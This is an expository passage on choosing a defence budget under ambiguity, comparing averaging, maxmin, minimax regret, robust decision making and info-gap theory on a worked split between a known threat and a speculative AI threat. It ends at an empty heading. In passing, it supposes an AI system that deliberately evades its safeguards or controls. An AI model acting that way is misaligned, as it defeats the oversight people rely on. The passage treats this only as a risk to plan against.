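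In the worked budget, suppose the planner again gives equal weight to losses of $1 million and $100 million. A convenient form of φ measures ambiguity aversion with a single number, α. The planner then minimises the average of *e*^(α × total loss), with losses in millions of dollars. When α is 0.05, the planner acts as if the $100 million figure had a 71% chance, and spends $4.43 million on B. As α rises from zero without limit, spending on B rises from $4.12 million towards the maxmin figure of $4.71 million.

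The choice of rule moves less than $0.6 million here, because B already looks much larger than A at even odds. If the planner gave the $100 million figure only a 10% chance, averaging would put $2.62 million on B, but maxmin would still put $4.71 million there.

### When the defence might not work

So far the planner has known how well B's defences work. Suppose they work as assumed with probability *q* and otherwise do nothing. B's remaining expected loss is then

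*L*(1 − *q*) + *qL*/(1 + *b*).

Spending can reduce only the second part. A maxmin planner therefore divides the budget as if B's loss were $100 million multiplied by the lowest value of *q* in the range. If the lowest chance that the defences work is 50%, B gets $4.11 million. At 20%, B gets $3.22 million, and at 1%, it gets $0.60 million. Below about a third of 1%, B gets nothing and all $6 million goes to A.

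The smooth model gives a similar result. The table assumes even odds on B's two possible losses and, in the last column, separate even odds on whether the defences work or do nothing. The second column shows the most the planner would pay to eliminate an undefended Threat B, which helps to interpret α.

| Ambiguity aversion (α) | Most the planner would pay to remove B | Spend on B if only its loss is in doubt | Spend on B if the defences may also do nothing |
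|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | $50.5m | $4.12m | $3.45m |
| 0.01 | $62.3m | $4.20m | $3.28m |
| 0.05 | $86.3m | $4.43m | $1.69m |
| 0.1 | $93.1m | $4.59m | $0.77m |
| Maxmin | $100m | $4.71m | $0 |

As ambiguity aversion increases, spending on B rises in the third column, where only the size of the threat is in doubt, because the worst case is a large loss that money can reduce. Spending on B falls in the fourth column, where the defences are in doubt too, because the worst case is then a large loss that money spent on B can't reduce, while money spent on A still does some good. A planner therefore can't use caution to decide how much speculative work to fund without first specifying whether the doubt is about the threat or the defences.

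A planner who uses maxmin can give up a lot for a small gain. If B's loss is $100 million and its defences do nothing, putting all $6 million on A saves $4.7 million compared with the earlier maxmin split. If the defences do work, the same decision costs $77.8 million. Most planners would want to know how likely the defences are to work before making that trade, but a maxmin planner considers only the lowest chance in the range.

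Doubt about how well defences work matters much less when it is moderate. Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, simulated an organisation choosing among 10 security controls to protect against 13 vulnerabilities. They varied the uncertainty about each control's effectiveness from 0% to 25%. This changed which controls were best, but at their larger budgets it never changed the average expected damage by more than 1 point on a 100-point scale. However, they spread the uncertainty around a best estimate for each control, and there may be no such estimate for an untested AI safeguard.

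### When test results make no difference

Under maxmin, testing B's defences may not affect the planner's decision. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, studied a policymaker who must choose between the status quo and a new policy using data that can't fully reveal which is better. One of their examples is a country deciding whether to copy a policy that others have tried. Even perfect data from abroad may leave the country unsure whether the policy would help at home.

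Ignoring the data and keeping the status quo is provably a maxmin choice under one main condition. The status quo's worst result must be just as bad when the new policy wouldn't help as when it would. A rule that sometimes adopts the policy then can't have a better worst case than a rule that never does.

Suppose the organisation's status quo is to spend everything on A, and it is considering moving some money to B. If B's defences might do nothing, the condition holds, because B can cause its full $100 million loss whether or not the defences would have worked. The planner can justify leaving the money on A whatever the test shows. If only the size of B's loss is uncertain, the condition fails, because the status quo does worst exactly when moving money to B would help most.

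The theorem applies to a planner who, before seeing the data, chooses a rule for responding to it and judges that rule by its worst case. A planner who narrows the range after seeing results may act differently. If tests convinced the advisers that the defences had at least a 20% chance of working, a maxmin planner with the new range would move $3.22 million to B. But a good laboratory result may not rule out probabilities below 20%.

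Montiel Olea and colleagues call maxmin ultra-pessimistic and turn to minimax regret, which compares each choice with the best one in hindsight. A common minimum standard for decision rules excludes a rule only if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. They show that in their setting this standard excludes no rule, however eccentric, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

### Cutting the loss or cutting its probability

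Economists who study prevention distinguish self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. Backups that limit the damage from a break-in are self-insurance, and a lock that keeps intruders out is self-protection.

Arthur Snow (2011) found that greater ambiguity aversion increases both self-insurance, which reduces the size of a possible loss, and self-protection, which reduces its probability. In his model, a little more of either narrows the gap between the expected results under different probabilities, and an ambiguity-averse person values that. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2013) agreed about self-insurance and found that ambiguity aversion also raises the amount of insurance people want, but that it may reduce self-protection.

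A backup system that halves the damage from Threat B's $1 billion disaster lowers the expected yearly loss by $0.5 million if the disaster's yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, and by $50 million if it is 1 in 10. The system saves most when the disaster is most likely, which is the case that worries an ambiguity-averse planner.

A safeguard that halves the probability has the same effect on expected loss. But suppose a safeguard would stop the disaster only if the true probability were 1 in 1,000, perhaps because it blocks careless misuse but not a system that can evade controls. The possible expected losses would then be zero and $100 million, slightly further apart than before, so an ambiguity-averse planner would value this safeguard at less than its average saving.

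A risk-averse person who gives extra weight to the case where disaster is likely may also buy less self-protection because of its cost. Suppose a safeguard cuts the probability of disaster by one percentage point, whatever the starting probability. It is no more effective when disaster is likely, but someone who buys it is then more likely to suffer the disaster anyway and have less money left to recover.

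The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on when people pay for prevention. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* models people who pay now against a loss that may come later, and derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases both kinds of prevention. In such models, people also need to be "ambiguity-prudent", which roughly means that they set more aside when the future becomes more ambiguous.

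Treich showed in 2010 that ambiguity aversion raises the value of a statistical life, provided extra money is worth more to people if they survive than if they die. Governments that base safety spending on this value might then spend more on ambiguous dangers, if they know how much the spending reduces the risk.

Insurance shows what happens when that last condition fails. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* studies customers who don't know how likely their insurer is to pay a valid claim. Ambiguity aversion lowers the amount of insurance these customers should buy. Alary and colleagues found that it raises demand when the doubt is about the loss instead. Likewise, in the worked budget, caution increases spending against an ambiguous threat but reduces spending on an ambiguous remedy.

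### How underwriters and others behave

In the early 1990s Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues asked professional underwriters to price hypothetical policies, such as cover for earthquake damage. The policy descriptions varied in whether experts agreed on the probability of a loss. The underwriters wanted higher premiums when the probability was ambiguous, and higher still when the size of the loss was uncertain too.

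Insurers may have business reasons to charge more for ambiguous risks, beyond a dislike of ambiguity. An insurer that misjudges a probability may repeat the mistake across thousands of policies, and the customers who accept its price may know more about the risk than it does. A budget holder can still use an insurer's quotes to estimate a reasonable level of ambiguity aversion. A planner with an α of 0.01 would pay up to $62.3 million to eliminate Threat B, which is 23% more than the threat's average loss. If insurers added much less than 23% for ambiguity on comparable risks, an α of 0.05 or 0.1 would be hard to defend.

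Ambiguity aversion may also be weaker than Ellsberg's examples suggest. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve adjusted the known odds in Ellsberg's bets to find when people were indifferent between known and unknown odds. Assuming that people treated the unknown colours as equally likely predicted their choices better than the rival theories did, and ambiguity aversion had only a secondary effect. They also note that studies usually find ambiguity aversion for gains, but some find that people prefer ambiguity when they face losses. Since defence budgets are about losses, a planner shouldn't assume that colleagues or the public share the preference for known odds.

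### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

Ambiguity aversion may be a mistake even if it is common. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that the choices people make in Ellsberg's examples look sensible only because each example involves a single decision. When people learn new information and choose again, the same preferences lead to behaviour that most economists would call irrational.

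An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Suppose a person will draw one ball and win $10 if it is yellow, and can first choose either red or black as a second winning colour. A maxmin planner chooses red, because red and yellow together have a known two-thirds chance, worth an expected $6.67. Black and yellow together might have only a one-third chance, worth $3.33.

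Suppose that before choosing, the person learns that the ball isn't yellow. Black now has at least a one-third chance, but there may be no red balls, so the maxmin choice switches to black. A person who foresees this switch would pay up to $3.33 not to receive the free information.

The person could avoid the switch by always sticking to the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this creates a different problem. Suppose the prize for yellow is sold as an optional extra. One maxmin planner, offered it for $3, buys it and plans to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow. Another, offered it for $4, declines and plans to bet on black. Once both know that the ball isn't yellow, the extra is worthless and they face the same choice, yet they choose differently because one of them has already spent $3.

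Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results reflect trade-offs that a reasonable person can accept. A theory can do any two of three things in full, but not all three: allow every attitude to ambiguity, require people to carry out their plans, and require them to decide only by what still lies ahead. Someone who refuses information does so to commit to red, and the information would do no harm if they could promise to stay with red. Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to choose an option that is worse in every case, but he thinks Al-Najjar and Weinstein find the other results embarrassing only as a matter of taste. Another reply, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, argues that many of their objections don't apply to newer models and that Ellsberg's urns are too narrow a test.

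Siniscalchi's reply is persuasive about the information example, at least for organisations. A board can decide before a test how each result will change the budget, which gives it the commitment that a single gambler lacks. The sunk-cost example is more troubling, because organisations already find it hard to ignore money they have spent, and a rule that requires them to consider it would make the problem worse.

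Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that Ellsberg's choices may reflect a habit from daily life. A stranger who offers a bet on an unknown urn may have filled it to make the other person lose, so avoiding such bets is sensible. People may carry this habit over to experiments, even though nobody there can manipulate the odds.

On this view, planning for the worst case is a good response to an intelligent attacker. The bank that made its two systems equally attractive to criminals was using a maxmin rule, because it chose the split with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The argument supports maxmin much less for accidents, because nobody chooses an accident's probability to hurt the planner. An AI system that deliberately evaded its safeguards would be more like an attacker than an accident.

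### Spending on other people's behalf

Many theories treat ambiguity aversion as a taste, like a dislike of risk. People may pay to satisfy their own tastes, but a grantmaker or official spends money to benefit others, who gain nothing when the funder feels more comfortable with a known probability.

Suppose a foundation can pay for a health programme that will save 50 lives or a research programme that might save 120 or none. It thinks the two research outcomes are equally likely but has little confidence in those odds. The research would save 60 lives on average, but a funder with the square-root φ would treat it as equivalent to saving only 30 and choose the health programme. Making that choice 20 times would save 1,000 lives, compared with an expected 1,200 from the research. The case for caution is weaker if the foundation's errors about the odds are independent, because they should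 partly cancel out over many grants, but they won't if all 20 estimates rest on the same mistaken view of AI.

An official has a better reason to be ambiguity-averse if the public is. People who would pay extra to avoid an ambiguous danger to themselves might reasonably want their government to do the same. Averaging also has a drawback when advisers disagree, because the official has to choose weights that some of the people affected may reject. Neither point justifies giving all the weight to the worst case, especially if that means refusing to fund a defence that probably works.

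Funders can rule out some splits without choosing any weights, by rejecting a split if another split does better under every probability in the range. When only the size of B's loss is in doubt, this excludes spending less than $0.60 million or more than $4.71 million on B. All the advisers should be able to accept those limits, whichever estimate they believe. If B's defences might do nothing, the lower limit falls to zero.

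## Splitting the budget to limit regret

Averaging needs odds that the organisation's advisers won't give, and maxmin looks only at the worst case. A planner who wants both ends of the range to count, without putting odds on them, can try to limit regret, the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice had the truth been known. If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the benefit of choice *c* when the truth is *s*, its regret is

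[the largest *w*(*d*, *s*) over all available choices *d*] − *w*(*c*, *s*).

The minimax-regret rule picks the choice whose largest regret, across all the scenarios considered possible, is smallest. Regret here means the amount of benefit forgone, not a feeling. Leonard Savage, whose sure-thing principle Ellsberg later challenged, proposed the rule in 1951.

### A known option against an uncertain one

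*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) applies the rule to a planner who must divide a population between a familiar treatment and a new one. The same calculation works for dividing money, as long as each dollar does as much good as the last.

Let *W* be the known value of the familiar option, and let *L* and *U* be the lowest and highest possible values of the new one, with *W* somewhere between them. The planner puts a share δ into the new option. If it turns out as well as possible, the planner should have put everything there, and the regret is (1 − δ)(*U* − *W*). If it turns out as badly as possible, the planner should have put nothing there, and the regret is δ(*W* − *L*). Raising δ shrinks the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

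(1 − δ)(*U* − *W*) = δ(*W* − *L*), which gives δ = (*U* − *W*)/(*U* − *L*).

Suppose a known programme yields 10 units of benefit per $1 million, and a speculative one yields anything from 0 to 40. To minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best choice, a planner gives the speculative programme (40 − 10)/(40 − 0), or 75%, of the budget. The largest regret is then 7.5 units per $1 million. It would be 30 if the planner funded only the known programme and 10 if they funded only the speculative one. If the speculative programme could also do harm, with a lower bound of −10, its share falls to 30/50, or 60%, and the largest regret rises to 12.

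The other rules don't split the money in this case. Maxmin puts everything into the known programme, because 10 is better than 0. Averaging puts everything into whichever programme has the higher mean. *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) illustrates the difference with an invented disease that kills everyone who doesn't receive the right one of two treatments. Experts give the second treatment a 70% chance of being the right one. A planner who wants the most survivors on average gives it to everybody, and accepts a 30% chance that everybody dies. A planner who values survivors on a logarithmic scale, so that each further death counts for more, gives it to 70% of people. A planner who ignores the odds and minimises regret gives each treatment to half the population, so half are certain to live.

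Often the familiar option isn't fully known either. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the share for two options that are both known only within bounds. If the lower and upper bounds are *L*ₐ and *U*ₐ for the familiar option and *L*ᵦ and *U*ᵦ for the new one, the new option gets

(*U*ᵦ − *L*ₐ)/[(*U*ᵦ − *L*ₐ) + (*U*ₐ − *L*ᵦ)].

If the known programme could yield anywhere from 8 to 12 units, the speculative programme's share is 32/44, or 73%. Moderate doubt about the measured threat therefore has little effect on the split.

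Manski contrasts his formula with the usual practice of keeping the status quo until strong evidence favours the innovation. That practice treats wrongly adopting an innovation as worse than wrongly rejecting one, and he sees no intrinsic reason for the asymmetry. A company that spends nothing on an AI threat until it has loss data follows the same practice, perhaps unintentionally.

### Solving the worked budget

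Returns diminish in the worked budget, so the simple formula doesn't apply, but the method still works. From here on, *L* again means B's initial loss in millions of dollars.

1. Find the best achievable result for each possible truth. If the planner knew *L*, the best split would leave a total loss of (4 + √*L*)²/8. That is $3.125 million when *L* is 1 and $24.5 million when *L* is 100.
2. Subtract this from the loss under the split actually chosen. The regret is 16/(1 + *a*) + *L*/(1 + *b*) − (4 + √*L*)²/8.
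3. Check only the two ends of the range. Each sensible split is exactly right for one value of *L*, where its regret is zero, and the regret grows as the truth moves away from that value in either direction.
4. Set the regrets at the two ends equal: 16/(1 + *a*) + 1/(1 + *b*) − 3.125 = 16/(1 + *a*) + 100/(1 + *b*) − 24.5.
5. The term for A cancels, which leaves 99/(1 + *b*) = 21.375. So 1 + *b* is 4.63, and the organisation spends $3.63 million on B and $2.37 million on A.

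The largest regret is then $1.84 million a year, whichever end of the range is true. A planner who averaged over the two ends, weighted by their probabilities, would choose the same split if they gave the $100 million figure about a 30% chance.

| Rule | Spend on B | Regret if B's loss is $1m | Regret if B's loss is $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | $4.71m | $4.05m | $0 |
| Averaging at even odds | $4.12m | $2.62m | $0.59m |
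| Minimax regret | $3.63m | $1.84m | $1.84m |
| Equal split | $3.00m | $1.13m | $4.50m |
| Everything on A | $0 | $0.16m | $77.79m |

Minimax regret's best feature may be how it handles defences that might not work. If B's defences might do nothing, B's budget falls from $4.71 million to zero under maxmin, but only from $3.63 million to $3.50 million under minimax regret. If the $3.50 million turns out to be wasted, the organisation loses $2.29 million more than it would have by spending that money on A. If the defences would have worked, spending nothing on them could cost it $77.8 million, which the maxmin calculation leaves out.

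### Recomputing the split as evidence arrives

A planner who splits the money also sees how the new option performs. Manski's adaptive version of the rule builds on this by applying the same formula each year to the bounds the evidence then supports.

His example is a school district that might add a summer programme before high school. The district measures success by how many of the four high-school grades a student completes in four years. The average under the existing curriculum is 2.7. Nobody has tried the programme, so its average could be anything from 0 to 4. In the scenario, 90% of the first students in the programme complete their first year, which raises the lower bound to 0.9 and reduces the upper bound to 3.9. Later results narrow the range further.

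| Year | Possible average with the programme | Share of new students who get it | Average for all new students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 | 3.10 |

Each year's students get the split that limits regret on the evidence available at the time, so no group makes a sacrifice for later ones. The district still learns from a much larger share of its students than most trials would include.

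Real results are usually noisier than this. Montiel Olea and colleagues found that when data can't show which option is better, more than one rule may minimise the maximum regret, and some randomise less than others. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret, so large mistakes count much more than small ones. The best rule then always splits, however narrow the bounds.

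The larger difficulty is that a speculative threat may produce no results at all. The school district sees grades every year, but the organisation facing Threat B will probably see another year without a $1 billion disaster, and a quiet year barely changes the estimated odds. Even if the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 10, it would take 29 quiet years in a row before such a run was less than 5% likely. The bounds hardly move, so the adaptive rule gives the same $3.63 million each year. Once the organisation has started to spend, quiet years are also ambiguous, because the defences may have prevented a disaster.

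A planner could use substitute measures, such as near misses or laboratory tests of what AI systems can do. Manski warns about substitutes in medicine, where trials of heart drugs may measure cholesterol because heart attacks take too long to appear. A laboratory test of an AI safeguard has the same weakness. Still, a study that moved the bounds would change how the rule splits the budget. Ruling out losses below $10 million would raise B's share to $3.98 million, and ruling out losses above $10 million would cut it to $1.74 million.

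Splitting isn't always possible, either. A bank can test a new safeguard by installing it in half its branches, but an AI catastrophe can't be confined to half the world for comparison. Manski makes the same point about carbon emissions, where governments can vary the rules from firm to firm but everyone shares the climate. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, names two other exceptions, large fixed costs and moral objections to treating similar people differently. Fixed costs are the more likely obstacle in a defence budget. Spending $1 million on a safeguard is a waste if it needs a $4 million laboratory before it has any effect.

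### Whoever sets the bounds sets the budget

In the simple example, the speculative programme gets 75% of the budget when its highest possible yield is 40. If an enthusiast persuades the planner that the yield could be 100, the share rises to 90%. At 1,000 it would be 99%. The enthusiast only has to show that nobody can rule out such a yield, however unlikely it is, and that is often easy for a speculative threat. A sceptic can lower the share in the same way by arguing that the programme might backfire.

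Diminishing returns weaken this effect but don't remove it. If the top of B's range rises from $100 million to $400 million, minimax regret raises B's spend from $3.63 million to $4.79 million. Maxmin would raise it to $5.67 million. Under minimax regret, the bottom of the range also affects B's spend, which it didn't under maxmin. Raising the bottom from $1 million to $50 million moves B's spend to $4.45 million.

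Manski says the list of possible truths is subjective but shouldn't be arbitrary. It should come from plausible theory combined with the available data, and the planner has to find it credible. He also warns that stronger assumptions make the bounds narrower but less credible, so a planner shouldn't assume away part of the range just because it is embarrassingly wide. This is good advice for school programmes, where the average can't go below 0 or above 4. It helps much less with AI catastrophes, where the theory itself is in dispute. An organisation can at least stop the team that would receive the money from setting the bounds, and can cap the upper bound at the most the organisation could lose.

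### Two objections to minimising regret

Toby Ord criticised regret-based planning in 2026 because he thinks it leads people to reject valuable long-term work on AI. Someone who spends five years writing a book or building an institution will feel foolish if transformative AI arrives first and makes the work pointless. Ord puts the chance of that within five years at about 20%, which reduces the project's expected value by a fifth, so a project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one is still much better. He wants people to maximise their expected impact instead of trying to avoid looking like a "chump".

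This criticism applies mainly to the feeling of regret, and much less to the formal rule. Suppose the quick project yields 1 unit per dollar and the long one yields either 10 or nothing. Minimax regret puts 90% of the money into the long project, close to the 100% that Ord's reasoning recommends. The two approaches disagree when success is unlikely. If the long project has only a 5% chance of success, it yields 0.5 units per dollar on average, so a planner who maximised expected impact would give it nothing. Minimax regret with bounds of 0 and 10 would still give it 90%.

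A defender of the rule can reply that anyone who believes the 5% figure should use that figure in setting the bounds. The bounds can be on expected value, so if everyone agrees that the chance is at most 5%, the long project's upper bound is 0.5 and its share falls to zero. On this view, a planner should use every probability the advisers accept and apply minimax regret only to what they still dispute. Ord's advice is close to a split, since he wants the AI safety community as a whole to cover every plausible timeline while individuals specialise.

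An older objection, which is harder to answer, is that adding an option nobody wants can change which of the others is chosen, because regret compares each choice with the best one available. Suppose a planner must fund one of these proposals in full.

| Proposal | Benefit if the AI threat is minor | Benefit if it is serious | Largest regret without the third proposal | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
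| Fraud team | 10 | 10 | **8** | 14 |
| AI monitoring | 0 | 18 | 10 | **10** |
| Untested AI safeguard | −20 | 24 | – | 30 |

When the only proposals are the fraud team and AI monitoring, the planner picks the fraud team. Adding the untested safeguard makes the planner switch to AI monitoring, even though the safeguard has the largest regret of the three and the other two proposals haven't changed. Averaging and maxmin don't have this problem, because they score each proposal only on its own results.

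One reply is that the new proposal increases the regret of choosing the fraud team, because if the threat is serious, the organisation could now have gained 24 units instead of 18. That explains the switch, but I doubt it would satisfy a board that had seen a manager win funding for monitoring by also proposing something reckless. A more practical reply is to settle the list of options first. Manski takes the set of choices as fixed before the analysis begins, and an organisation can do the same by admitting only proposals it would seriously consider funding. In the worked budget, the list is every way of dividing $6 million, which leaves little room to change the result by adding a proposal.

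### When to divide the money equally

If a planner knows almost nothing about any of the options, the much simpler rule of splitting the budget equally may be enough. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal about investors who have a best guess at the probabilities of different returns but don't trust it. The investors also consider every set of probabilities within some distance of that guess, and choose the portfolio with the best worst-case result. As the distance grows, that portfolio approaches an equal split, with 1/*N* of the money in each of *N* investments.

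The reason seems to be that spreading money reduces the variation in results. The theorem uses measures of risk that penalise variation, for example by adding the standard deviation to the expected loss. A reader commenting on the summary asked why, without such a penalty, an equal split would be any better than putting everything into one option at random. Diminishing returns might give a funder who doesn't mind variation a reason to split the budget, but the theorem assumes constant returns, so it doesn't show this.

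The result also requires the ambiguity to be high and similar for every option. It therefore can't be used to divide money between A and B, because A has loss records, but it is better suited to dividing B's share. If the organisation has three untested AI safeguards and no good reason to prefer any of them, it could give each $1.21 million of the $3.63 million. Keeping the money is another option, but it should get only an equal share if its value is just as ambiguous, so deep uncertainty isn't a reason to do nothing. The planner has to count the options honestly, because a team that described one of the three safeguards as two would get about $1.82 million instead of $1.21 million.

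### Fixing a rule for safety compute in advance

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to a budget of computing power instead of dollars. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among research to make its models more capable, research to make them safer, and serving customers. At "full speed" the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. A regulator wants to lower the probability of catastrophe during an 18-month period of rapid progress, but must fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works.

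Gan considers 13 possibilities, which he calls technologies. In some, safety research is only a quarter or half as productive as in the baseline. In others, its results transfer poorly to stronger models, the danger continues after the 18 months, or safety research also makes models more capable, which he calls spillover. The regulator can take at most 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the period, and cannot delay any advance in capability by more than a year. Regret is the number of percentage points by which the probability of catastrophe exceeds what it would be under the best fixed shares chosen by someone who knew which technology applied.

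If customers can use all the computing that capability research frees up at the end of the period, the minimax-regret rule keeps capability research at 50%, raises safety research to 14.5% and leaves 35.5% for customers. The largest regret with this split is 5.90 points.

| Technology | Catastrophe at full speed | Catastrophe under the rule | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0 |
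| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0 |
| Spillover into capability | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Spillover, and safety gains that grow with total computing | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |
| Danger continues at full strength afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |

If customers can't use the freed computing, they lose less when capability research slows, and the rule cuts capability research to 41% while giving safety research 14%. The largest regret is then 4.86 points, compared with 8.92 if the regulator took all the extra computing for safety research from customers.

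Not knowing how productive safety research is causes the regulator almost no regret, because nearly the same shares are best whether it works well or badly. Not knowing whether there is spillover, meaning that safety research also speeds up capability research, causes more. With spillover, extra safety work causes less delay and costs customers less, so a regulator that knew about it could allocate more to safety. Learning whether spillover exists would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would leave it unchanged.

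The table also shows that low regret does not imply low risk. In the last row, the rule has no regret, but a catastrophe is still almost certain because no other split the regulator could afford would do noticeably better. Gan points out that measuring regret in probability also compresses differences near 100%, and that a measure based on the underlying hazard might rank the rules differently.

Gan's 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he presents it as a judgement, not an estimate. The comparison covers only shares that stay constant, and in his other calculations, where the technology is known, concentrating safety research early lowers the baseline risk to about 51%. Gan also chose the 13 technologies himself. Like the bounds on Threat B, they set the range of cases in which regret is measured, and adding a fourteenth in which safety research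 achieved nothing might change the answer.

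## Testing a split across many possible futures

Each rule so far takes a range for Threat B and returns one split of the budget. A planner can also start with a proposed split and search for the conditions in which it fails. Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed around the turn of the century, does this by testing the split in many computer-simulated futures, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on probabilities before the search begins.

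### How RAND tests a plan

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a cycle that people and computers work through together.

1. Frame the choice. Analysts list the available actions, the uncertainties that nobody controls, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them.
2. Propose some plans.
3. Simulate each plan in hundreds to millions of futures, each with a different combination of uncertain values.
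4. Search for futures in which the most promising plan does badly, and find out what those futures have in common.
5. Revise the plan and test it again. When revision stops helping, ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different plan.

A robust plan does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful futures, because participants can discard an impossible one later, but leaving one out may hide a serious weakness in the plan.

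One demonstration of the method used a simple model of economic growth and the environment in a rich North and a poor South up to 2100. One plan held pollution per dollar of output constant in both regions. It looked robust until a computer searched for its worst case from 500 random starting points. In that future, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and enforcing the limit anyway wrecked the South's economy.

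The researchers then added a "safety valve", which relaxed the limit if costs passed 1% of GDP. The revised plan did badly in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of these, growth was fast, the environment was fragile, and unchecked pollution led to waves of epidemics. The best alternative in those 51 futures was a looser limit with no safety valve. Lempert and colleagues calculated that policymakers should switch to it only if they thought each of the 51 was nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would give the 51 a combined chance of nearly 19%.

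Policymakers therefore still have to judge a probability, but they make one judgement about a specific choice at the end instead of dozens at the start. The threshold also depends on what the model includes, and it fell from nearly ten times to five when the researchers added an unforeseen advance in technology. They present the exercise as a demonstration and make no policy recommendations from it.

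RAND has also used the method on defence budgets. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren et al., 2016) applied it to planning a mix of munitions.

### Setting a target for the worked budget

Suppose the organisation's board wants the total remaining loss to be at most $10 million a year. A split of the $6 million meets that target if

16/(1 + *a*) + *L*/(1 + *b*) ≤ 10,

so the largest loss from B that it can tolerate is (1 + *b*) × (10 − 16/(1 + *a*)). The table gives this limit for the splits that earlier rules produced, and for the split that tolerates the most. The last two columns repeat the test with a larger loss from A, and with defences against B that achieve half as much per dollar.

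| Spend on A / B | Reason for the split | Limit on B's loss, original assumptions | Limit if A's loss is $24m | Limit if B's defences are half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.40m / $0.60m | Best if B's loss is $1m | $12.0m | $10.0m | $9.8m |
| $3.00m / $3.00m | Equal split | $24.0m | $16.0m | $15.0m |
| $2.58m / $3.42m | Tolerates the most | $24.4m | $14.6m | $15.0m |
| $2.37m / $3.63m | Minimax regret | $24.3m | $13.3m | $14.8m |
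| $1.29m / $4.71m | Maxmin | $17.1m | Always misses | $10.1m |

The maxmin split spends the most on B but leaves room for a smaller loss from B than the equal split does. A still causes a $7 million loss under the maxmin split, so B can add only $3 million before the organisation misses the target. If A's undefended loss is $24 million instead of $16 million, the loss from A alone is enough to miss the target. A planner who worried only about B, the speculative threat, would miss this weakness because it comes from A's remaining loss.

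The equal split looks like the best choice here. It gives up $0.4 million of tolerance on the original assumptions and gains $1.4 million if A turns out worse than expected. A planner can do this test by hand because there are so few uncertainties, but a real budget might have 20, and only a computer could search the combinations.

No split of this budget meets the target if B's loss is above $24.4 million. If the loss is $100 million, the organisation would need a budget of $17.6 million to reach the target. The board can look for more money or cheaper defences, or accept the risk that B's loss falls in the upper part of the range. RAND's final step can help it decide whether to accept that risk. If B's loss is either $1 million or $100 million, the maxmin split has a lower expected loss than the equal split only if the chance of the $100 million loss is above 39%.

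The choice of target also affects the split. The most tolerant split puts $4.06 million into A if the target is $5 million, but $4.47 million into B if the target is $20 million. The board should therefore base the target on how much loss the organisation can bear, and set it before anyone calculates which team would benefit.

### How wrong an estimate can be

Info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, also tests plans against a target, but it starts from a single best estimate. The planner asks how wrong that estimate can be before the plan misses its target. If *L*₀ is the estimate of B's loss, the robustness of a split is the largest error α for which

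16/(1 + *a*) + *L*/(1 + *b*) ≤ 10 whenever *L* is within α of *L*₀.

Suppose the planner's estimate is $10 million. The equal split can tolerate an error of $14 million, or 140% of the estimate. The maxmin split can tolerate 71%, and the split with $5.40 million for A can tolerate only 20%. The planner chooses the split with the largest tolerance, which is again $2.58 million for A and $3.42 million for B.

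The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich thinks info-gap decision theory is a poor way to handle severe uncertainty. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that its robustness test is a simple case of the maxmin rule and the same as the radius of stability, an established measure that covers only the area around the estimate. On his website, *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, he calls the approach a prescription for "voodoo decision-making". According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, some authors do distinguish the theory from maxmin.

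The starting point can affect which plan info-gap theory ranks higher. For example, suppose one plan misses the target only if B's loss is between $12 million and $15 million, because the government would take over the defence of anything larger. Another plan misses the target whenever the loss is above $16 million. Starting from an estimate of $10 million, info-gap theory ranks the second plan higher because that plan can tolerate an error of $6 million, compared with $2 million for the first. But the second plan fails over most of the range up to $100 million, while the first fails over only a small part of it. Robust decision making would reveal this because it samples the whole range.

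Sniedovich's objection is strong for Threat B, where any single estimate is little more than a guess. It is much weaker for Threat A, because the organisation based its $16 million estimate on five years of records, so it makes sense to ask how far that estimate could be wrong. If the loss from B is $10 million, the equal split still meets the target as long as the loss from A is no more than $30 million.

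### Defences that work against both threats

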